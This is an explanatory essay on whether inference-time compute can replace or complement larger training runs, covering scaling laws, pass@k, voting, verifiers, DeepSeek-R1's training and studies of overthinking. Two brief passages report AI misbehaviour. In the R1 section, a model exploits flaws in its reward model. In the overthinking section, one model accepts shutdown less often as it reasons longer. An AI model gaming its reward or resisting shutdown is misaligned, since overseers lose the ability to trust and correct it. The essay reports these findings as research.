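# Reasoning models and inference-time compute: substitute for, or complement to, larger training runs?

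## Training compute, inference compute and what the question means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Running it repeatedly produces sentences, answers and computer code. Training compute is the computation used to build the model, while inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, which is needed again for every question.

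For years, developers improved models mainly by using more training compute. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the leading models have been reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text) before the answer, so that using more inference compute on a question produces a better answer. Around the same time, press reports described a slowdown in the returns to pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. These developments raised the question of whether inference compute could replace ever larger training runs or only works in combination with them. The answer affects how far a small developer can catch up with a large one, and whether the size of a training run is still a good guide to what a model can do.

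### What training costs

Models read and write tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text and code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable.

The measure of error is the loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the tokens of unseen text. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 in natural logarithms.

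Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. It may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer, because that is also a plausible continuation (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They train it on examples of instructions and good responses, and they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well.

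The usual cost estimates go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. To process one token, a model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so about 2N FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Hence:

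- training N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP;
- generating one token with the finished model takes about 2N FLOP.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling laws, still uses the factor of six. For models that send each token through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters in that part.

The estimate of 2N leaves out the compute used to process the earlier text when generating each token, which matters for reasoning models. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this extra compute to 2N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values it holds for each token). For a width of 8,192, the extra is about 1% at 1,000 tokens. At 98,000 tokens it equals 2N, which doubles the compute per token. The common rule that an answer twice as long takes twice the compute is therefore fine for ordinary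 answers but gives too low an estimate for very long chains of thought.

### The Chinchilla result

With a fixed amount of training compute, a developer can train a model with more parameters (N) on fewer tokens (D), or the reverse. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into N, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier work's use of the same training schedule for runs of different lengths, and partly to the small size of most of its models.

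They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same training compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from Chinchilla's ratio.

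The reason a fixed ratio comes out at all is visible in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest error any model can reach, the second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too few tokens. If the two exponents are equal, the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with α near 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The ratio is not fixed at 20, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites later work in which better data called for fewer tokens per parameter.

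The Chinchilla rule is also dated because it minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Training and inference compute both grow with the number of parameters, N, but only training compute grows with the number of training tokens, D. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has a reason to choose a smaller model and train it on far more tokens than the rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this practice, called overtraining, as deliberate. "A larger training run" can thus mean a bigger model or a longer-trained one, and only the bigger model needs more compute for each answer.

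Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating one token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^14, less than a billionth of the training compute. In general, a model's total inference compute matches its training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, since 6ND / 2N = 3D. For Chinchilla that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 4.2 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. If a chain of thought brought each answer to 20,000 tokens, the total would be 210 million answers.

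### Three things called inference scaling

People use the phrase "inference scaling" for different things, which support different conclusions.

- **More compute per question.** A finished model writes a longer chain of thought, or makes several attempts, and the answer improves. The parameters stay as they are. This is inference-time scaling in the strict sense, also called test-time scaling.
- **Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use the extra compute.** This is training compute. The distinction is easy to lose, because during reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing attempts, which is the same operation as answering a customer. But the purpose is to change the parameters, and the developer pays once. Raschka (2025), in *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference*, remarks that plots of the two kinds of scaling make them look like alternatives, when reasoning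 models usually combine heavy training with longer answers.
- **Growing total use.** A company may need ten times the chips because it has ten times the customers, with no single question getting any more compute than before.

If a reasoning model beats its predecessor, the gain may come from the longer answers, the reinforcement learning, or both. If a company spends more on inference, that does not by itself show that inference has become a better way to improve performance. Formal work also has to treat these cases separately. An earlier extension of the Chinchilla analysis dealt with the total volume of single answers. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, had to formulate a new problem to cover repeated attempts at the same question, where the number of attempts affects both the compute used and the success rate.

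Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a better base model improves all later answers at a large up-front cost, while extra inference compute improves only the current answer but can be directed to the questions that need it.

### Substitutes and complements

Training and inference compute are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other at the same performance. They are complements if more of one raises the gain from adding the other. Both can be true, since they answer different questions, but the debate often treats them as rival answers. Some researchers assume both. In the model that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts, performance depends on training compute multiplied by inference compute, so doubling the training and halving the inference leaves performance unchanged.

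The simplest way to use more inference compute on a question is to try it several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to evaluate Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem.

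Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

More training shows up as a higher p, more inference compute as a higher k.

| Success rate of one attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Gain from 1 to 10, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
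| 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | 55.1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 49.9 |
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10.0 |

A model with p = 0.01 needs 100 attempts to reach a 63% chance of at least one success, while a model with p = 0.1 reaches 65% in ten. Better training can therefore substitute for about 90 attempts, and extra attempts can substitute for better training. The two are also complements, because better training raises the return to sampling. Going from one attempt to ten adds about 9 percentage points for the weaker model and 55 for the stronger one.

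Whether the substitution is worthwhile depends on how much compute each attempt takes. If p rose because the model has ten times the parameters, each token takes ten times the compute, so ten attempts with the large model use as much as 100 equally long ones with the small model, and there is little or no saving at inference. If p rose because the developer trained the same model for longer, an attempt of the same length takes no more compute than before, so needing fewer attempts saves inference compute.

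If p = 0, more attempts don't help. Chen and colleagues show three problems on which a single Codex attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The hardest needs 100 attempts for a 39% chance of at least one success, according to the formula. When p is much smaller than that, the attempts needed become too expensive to run, so in practice a tiny p is little different from zero.

This also makes averages misleading. Suppose one problem has p = 0.2 and another has p = 0. The average is 0.1, and putting 0.1 into the formula gives 65% for ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, because the second problem is never solved. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar effect in real benchmarks. On each single problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula requires,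 but the benchmark average improves much more slowly. They attribute this to a small share of problems with extremely low p.

The formula also holds only for independent attempts. The steps of a chain of thought build on one another, so pass@k is at best a rough proxy for longer reasoning. It also counts a success if any attempt is right, which assumes that someone can always identify the right one. A version of Codex with further training solved 77.5% of the problems when Chen and colleagues used the test suite to pick the best of 100 attempts, and 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a compatible result using a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, extra attempts beat extra training when the method of choosing between answers is good and the task is easy enough,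 and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

### Why the verdict depends on the scale

In the table, the gain from extra attempts rises with p to a peak of about 70 points near p = 0.23, then falls, because a model that nearly always succeeds on the first try has little left to gain. Training that raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the gain from extra attempts from 50 points to 10. Training and inference compute are therefore complements on hard problems but not on easy ones, and on a benchmark that models have almost solved, they will look like pure substitutes.

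Even when success rates are far from the ceiling, whether training and inference compute look like complements depends on how success is measured. Ten attempts help the model with p = 0.1 more than the one with p = 0.01 in percentage points. The weaker model gains more in relative terms, with its success rate rising 9.6-fold compared with 6.5-fold for the stronger model. If we instead count how many times the failure rate halves, each attempt is worth more at a higher p, and the complementarity never fades. All three scales are valid, so a claim that inference compute "multiplies" the value of training, or that it does not, means little unless we know which scale was used.

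At least one study has directly measured, in small models, how the benefit of pretraining compute changes with the number of attempts per problem. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters to sample answers to 128 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They fitted a curve in which minus the logarithm of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, falls towards a floor as a power of pretraining compute. The exponent rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to about 0.375 with thousands. Ten times the pretraining compute therefore cuts the part of this quantity above the floor by a factor of 2.4 with thousands of attempts, compared with 1.3 with one.

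That looks like complementarity on a logarithmic scale, which the simple formula with a single p would not have predicted. But it deserves some caution. The curve fitted to single attempts levels off at a success rate of about 14%, however much pretraining compute one adds. Much stronger models have since solved most of GSM8K at the first attempt, so the curve cannot hold far outside the range of the Pythia models. The attempts also came from base models, with an automatic check to find the right answer.

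### Competition for the same chips, and the question in testable form

Training and inference also compete for hardware. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens and then processing T tokens for customers takes roughly 6ND + 2NT floating-point operations. With a fixed stock of chips, a larger T leaves less compute for the next training run. This is true whether training and inference are substitutes or complements, so the way a company divides its chips does not show which they are. According to Zhao, the best division depends on the number of future questions, how long users will wait, and whether there is a reliable way to recognise a better answer.

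To make the question testable, fix a set of tasks and a way of scoring, and write S(T, I) for the score of a model with training compute T that uses inference compute I per question. (T is now compute, not tokens.)

- **Substitution.** Train a second model with a tenth of the compute. Is there some larger amount of inference compute, I′, at which S(T/10, I′) equals S(T, I)? If so, how large is I′/I? A ratio of 5 would make inference a practical replacement, a ratio of 10,000 a replacement in name only, and if no finite I′ exists there is no replacement at all.
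- **Complementarity.** Is S(10T, 10I) − S(10T, I) larger than S(T, 10I) − S(T, I)? That is, does the same tenfold increase in inference compute add more to the model with more training?
- **Competition.** With total compute fixed, which split between training and inference gives the best score over all the questions customers will ask, and does the training share grow or shrink as the total grows?

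For reasoning models, each test must separate training compute into pretraining and reinforcement learning, because the argument over ever larger runs is mostly about pretraining. The clearest comparison would give base models of different sizes the same reinforcement learning and the same inference compute per question, and measure whether the performance gap between them narrows or widens as both amounts increase.

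## How a model turns extra computation into better answers

Methods of inference-time scaling differ mainly in how they identify the right answer, which pass@k does not specify. Some need a way to check answers while the model is in use, but a reasoning model mostly doesn't, because its developer checked answers during training.

### Majority voting

The easiest method is to sample many independent answers and return the most common one. This requires no checker or further training, but a program must be able to compare the answers exactly, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. The method suits AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition with numerical answers, but not essays or proofs, because two good ones almost never match word for word.

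Voting favors the model's most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches 65% with three votes and nearly 100% with a very large number. A model that is right 40% of the time drops to 35% with three votes and to nearly zero with a very large number. With more possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, as long as no single wrong answer is more common.

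OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports the effect of voting among 64 answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, from 50.6% to 56.1%. It raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions o1's score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. These small changes in o1's scores could be noise, but extra votes can't correct a mistake that a model makes almost every time. Voting helps when answers vary between attempts, and *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that reasoning models still have high variance.

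### Choosing with a verifier

A verifier scores finished answers. It can be a set of tests for a program or a second model trained to predict whether an answer is right. The system samples many answers and returns the one with the highest score. It can therefore return a right answer that turns up only once, which it couldn't do by voting.

OpenAI's results on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, illustrate how much depends on the verifier. A version of o1 with extra training in programming generated many candidate programs for each problem, and the rules allowed it to submit 50 per problem. The system chose these using the public test cases, tests the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while randomly chosen submissions averaged 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored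 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's grader in effect served as a perfect verifier. The model could already write much better programs than its official score suggests, but the selection method gained only 57 of the 206 points between random choice and the higher limit.

Wrong programs can also pass tests. Raschka describes S*, a 2025 method for code that tries to address this. It first repairs candidate programs until they pass the public tests, then looks for a new input on which two of the passing programs give different answers. In one of his examples, two programs check whether a number is a perfect square. Both handle 25 correctly, but one wrongly accepts 10^16 + 1 because of a rounding error.

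### Searching over partial solutions

When a model generates a whole solution before checking it, one bad step can waste the work spent on the rest. Tree search evaluates solutions before they are complete. The model proposes several next steps, a scoring model rates each resulting partial solution, and the system continues only from the best ones. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. Monte Carlo tree search uses the results of earlier explorations to decide which branch to extend next.

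Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. A single attempt succeeds 35% of the time (0.9^10). With three complete attempts and a perfect check at the end of each, the model succeeds 72% of the time. With a perfect check after every step and up to three tries at each step, it succeeds 99% of the time and still takes at most 30 steps in total.

Judging half a solution is much harder than judging a final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, points out that a model writing a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict its early text, which makes that text a poor guide to the result. Raschka notes that DeepSeek listed both step-by-step scoring models and Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. He also reports a benchmark of inference-time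 methods on eleven reasoning and planning tasks, in which no method was consistently best.

### One long chain of thought, or several agents

Most current reasoning models rely on a single long chain of thought, a technique that began with prompting ordinary models to work step by step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that if an early step in a single chain is wrong, everything after it builds on the mistake. Models like o1 and R1 partly overcome this weakness because training has taught them to check their work, go back and try another approach. *o1 a technical primer*, an analysis on the Alignment Forum, calls this implicit search. The model explores alternatives inside the text it writes, without a separate program to manage the branches.

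A long chain of reasoning needs no verifier when the model is in use. However, it is slow because the model must write its tokens one at a time, whereas independent attempts can run in parallel.

Budget forcing is a crude way to control the length of a reasoning chain. To lengthen the chain, the system replaces the model's stop signal with the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. To shorten it, the system inserts the stop signal early. The model s1-32B combined budget forcing with training on only 1,000 worked examples. Its developers found budget forcing more effective than majority voting, though Raschka objects that they did not compare it with stronger parallel methods such as beam search.

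A system can also run several agents in parallel on one task, each a copy of the model with its own chain of thought. This requires a task that the system can divide and a way to combine the results. For example, the Ultra setting of GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July 2026, uses four subagents (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). Raschka had no benchmark results for Ultra, but expected it to score about as well as the Max setting and finish faster. If he is right, the extra agents mainly save time.

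### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1. DeepSeek published one for R1 in January 2025, and it is fairly simple. The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are active for each token, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. Each training step worked like this:

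1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A fixed prompt tells it to reason first and then give an answer.
2. An automatic check scores every answer. In mathematics, a final answer that matches the reference earns 1 and any other earns 0. A separate reward covers correct formatting.
3. The algorithm compares each answer with the others for the same question and computes its advantage.
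4. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, defines the advantage of answer i as:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of eight answers, two of them right, and ignore the formatting reward. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Other groups of eight give:

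| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a correct answer most strongly when correct answers to that question are rare. When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the correctness reward provides no training signal. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, about 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one right answer. At a probability of 0.0001, only 0.16% do, and nearly all the computation is wasted. So for hard problems, this kind of training needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally, which is one reason to expect pretraining and reinforcement learning to be complements.

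The update applies to the whole output, including the chain of thought, although the reward for correctness depends only on the final answer. A limit on how much an answer's probability can change keeps any single update from being too large, and a small penalty keeps the model near a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards. Using the group's average instead removes the need for that model. Guo and colleagues also argue that the older algorithm's per-token penalty may discourage long answers.

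R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Majority voting raised the final figure to 86.7%. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy at the easier levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

The answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although neither the accuracy reward nor the formatting reward increased with length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000.

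The fact that answers got longer and better together doesn't prove that length caused the improvement. Better evidence comes from step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and average length jumped. R1-Zero may have picked up some of its reasoning style from its pretraining data, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI models and a good deal of reasoning text.

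R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started again from the base model and added several stages:

- The team trained the model on thousands of readable chains of thought. After this stage the model scored only 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.
- Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with a reward for keeping to one language, brought it back to 74.0%.
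- The team then trained on about 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were reasoning problems with correct answers sampled from the model. (DeepSeek also used these examples for distillation into smaller models.)
- A last round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning with general requests.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, but it was more useful in general. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses to everyday instructions, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%.

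This training method works best when a program can check the answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because they are hard to verify. To train for helpfulness, it used a reward model trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. When the reward model was used for more steps, the model being trained learned to exploit its flaws, so the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It is therefore unclear how much reasoning training can improve performance on tasks whose answers can't be checked reliably.

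The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 chips. DeepSeek estimates that this cost $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate excludes the cost of the base model, which the reinforcement learning required as a starting point.

### The two charts in OpenAI's announcement

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two scatter plots that became the standard picture of inference-time scaling. One plots accuracy on AIME, with one attempt per problem, against training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. In both, accuracy rises smoothly along a logarithmic compute axis, on which equal steps multiply the compute by the same factor.

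Neither horizontal axis has any numbers, so readers can't tell from the charts how many points of accuracy a tenfold increase in compute adds. They also can't work out how much inference compute would replace a given amount of training, because the same distance along the two axes could represent very different amounts of compute.

OpenAI uses "train-time compute" to mean reinforcement learning. Neither chart includes pretraining, so the charts don't show whether a larger base model would help more or less than longer reasoning. OpenAI also doesn't state how long o1's answers were at each point on the training chart. If they grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, part of the apparent gain from training compute came from inference compute.

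OpenAI did give numbers for repeated attempts on the 2024 AIME:

| Method | Accuracy | Average problems solved out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 74% | 11.1 |
| Majority vote among 64 samples | 83% | 12.5 |
| Best of 1,000 samples, ranked by a learned scoring function | 93% | 13.9 |

Going from one sample to 64 takes roughly 64 times the compute and adds 9 points. Going from 64 to 1,000 takes another 16 times as much compute and adds 10 points, but the selection method also changed from voting to a trained verifier, so the extra samples can't account for all of that gain. These figures also exclude the compute used to train the verifier.

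### How effort settings work

Early reasoning models controlled the length of their own reasoning. R1 does this too, using fewer tokens on simple problems and more on hard ones, though Guo and colleagues still saw it reason too long about easy questions. Later models let the user choose how much reasoning to allow. According to Raschka, GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings. Other models accept a maximum number of reasoning tokens.

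A developer can train such a setting with the same kind of reinforcement learning used for R1. The prompt states the requested effort, and the reward includes a penalty for tokens that is high at low effort and close to zero at high effort. Suppose the penalty at low effort is 0.03 per 1,000 tokens. A right answer, worth 1 before the penalty, then gets a reward of 0.94 if it takes 2,000 tokens and 0.70 if it takes 10,000. Both rewards are higher than that of any wrong answer, so correctness still comes first. If only the long attempts at a hard question succeed, they get the positive advantage, but if all the attempts succeed, the shorter ones get it. Over many questions, the model learns to save tokens where it can still answer correctly.

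Even a small length penalty can have a large effect on training. R1's formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so when every answer in the group is right, tiny differences in length turn into large advantages. A designer who overlooks this could end up teaching the model brevity as strongly as correctness.

Supervised training is another option. The developer collects short and long solutions, labels each with an effort level, and trains the model to produce solutions that match the level given in the prompt. A hard token limit needs no special training, but it can cut the model off before it finishes.

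These controls only loosely determine how long a model reasons. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length of the reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in reasoning models, likewise measures the tokens each model used instead of relying on the requested budget. A chart of accuracy against effort setting therefore shows only roughly how accuracy changes with compute, unless it also reports the tokens used.

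### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. They tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, in two ways. In "controlled overthinking", they asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. In "natural overthinking", they didn't mention length, took five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

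One task was trivial counting with distractions. For example, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are; the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest, though it didn't fall this way in the controlled test. o3's accuracy was more stable. When the distractions were pieces of Python code, longer reasoning helped o3 in the controlled test and hurt Claude Opus 4.

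The reasoning text suggests that this happened because the models tried to use everything in the prompt, including the irrelevant parts. They also too readily treated questions as familiar puzzles. In a variant that imitated famous paradoxes but ended with a trivial question, adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because they disguised the paradox.

Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. In this dataset, study hours correlated with actual grades at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and they got worse. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely fixed this, so the problem was missing information as much as excessive reasoning.

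On logic puzzles, longer answers were clearly less accurate when models chose their own length, but asking them to reason more had mixed effects and sometimes helped. Models may write more when they are already failing to solve a puzzle, which would make length look harmful even if it didn't cause the errors. The controlled test, in which models were asked to reason more, is a better guide to cause, and its evidence that length does harm is weaker.

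The study also included 15 sets of safety questions, one of which asked models how they felt about being shut down. With longer reasoning, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the other safety trends were flat or noisy.

Gema and colleagues had to build these tasks specially. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the same models stayed highly accurate as they reasoned for longer. The results show that the failure exists, but not that it is common, and companies have since replaced the tested models.

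Two papers from 2026 find a similar limit on ordinary benchmarks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey, describes performance that rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. *Thinking Long, but Short* reports that forcing a model to continue eventually produces repetitive text, and that shorter answers are more accurate on average. It also discusses majority voting that accounts for the length of each answer. But models can also abandon promising approaches too soon. Raschka describes research on this "underthinking", in which discouraging a model from switching approaches improved accuracy.

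Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, stopped models after each step of their reasoning and forced them to answer. This showed when a model could first answer correctly and whether it later switched to a wrong answer. Most of the models work with images as well as text. One of them, MM-Eureka, scored 75.8% on a multiple-choice benchmark without reasoning, 76.4% with its usual reasoning, and 86.0% if the experimenters stopped it at its first right answer.

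Nobody could use that last method in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. Like pass@k, it also gives credit for lucky guesses, since a right answer at any step counts as a success. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet models lost right answers more often on open questions (24% compared with 11%). That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the 10-point gap a real stopping rule could recover. The early-stopping methods they tried shortened the reasoning but didn't prevent these losses.

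Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing to test two models with 32 billion parameters each, s1-32B and a version of R1, on 60 AIME problems:

| Reasoning tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The flattening is clear, but the decline at the end is less clear. For R1-32B, it is 0.9 points, about half a problem out of 60. The paper's counts of answers that changed from right to wrong are not reliable evidence either. The paper defines each count as covering all changes from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, but reports 31 changes starting from 1,000 tokens and 79 starting from 12,000. The shorter range can't contain more changes than the longer one. A separate result on MATH problems is more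 plausible. The best budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level and 7,500 for the hardest.

If the accuracy figures are roughly right, they also show a limit to how far longer reasoning can substitute for training. s1-32B never scores above 47.6%, which R1-32B passes somewhere between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The two models are the same size but were trained differently, and a longer chain of thought did not make up for that difference at the budgets tested.

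## Scaling laws that trade training against inference

Unlike a single comparison such as the one between R1-32B and s1-32B, a scaling law shows how many times more inference compute makes up for ten times less training compute, and where that trade stops working. Researchers have published such exchange rates since 2021, but none of the fitted rates below comes from a reasoning model. The data come from a board game, code and mathematics models from 2022, and small base models.

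### Search in a board game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and a tree search improves its choice of moves. The networks differed in size and length of training, and the boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones rated the programs by Elo, the chess system in which the gap between two ratings gives the odds of winning, and set perfect play at zero.

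Jones varied inference compute by changing the size of the search tree. He trained every program with 64-node trees, then tested some of them on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. Each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut the search about 15-fold at the same Elo, until the tree had only one node and could not shrink further.

A program with a tenth of another's training needs about 15 times the search to match its strength. Programs of equal strength have roughly the same value of T × I^0.85, where T is training compute and I is inference compute. This is close to the simple product, T × I, that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes. If the rate held over the whole range of tree sizes, search could replace at most a factor of about 200 in training. In practice it holds over a shorter range, because more search adds little to a very weak program or to one that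 already plays almost perfectly.

Jones hadn't expected search during a game to replace training so easily, since it takes far less compute. He thought it could because search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position the program might meet. The same reasoning applies to a language model answering a single question. But a Hex program can simulate future moves exactly, because it has the rules and can determine who has won. A language model has nothing comparable for most questions people ask it.

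### Epoch AI's exchange rates

Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked for similar trades across several techniques. They worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They arrived at three rates for replacing training with inference, relative to models such as GPT-4:

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
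|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or narrow skills such as rhyming | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or that divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

These were expectations, and the evidence for them was uneven. For search, Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search, which he had given as a single figure, varies with the strength of the program. Weak Hex programs needed a little more than 40 times the search to make up for 10 times less training, while strong ones needed 13 times the search to make up for 40 times less. Close to perfect play, the trade was no longer possible, because larger networks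 alone could not get past about −500 Elo and any further improvement had to come from search.

For repeated sampling, they used published results from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, and scored them in two ways. Under pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, their fitted curve implied that a millionfold increase in inference compute could replace a 1,000-fold or greater increase in training compute. When the system could submit only ten of its programs, a 28-fold increase in inference could replace a 10-fold increase in training, and additional inference could not replace any more. The two cases used the same model and problems and differed only in how many attempts could be checked.

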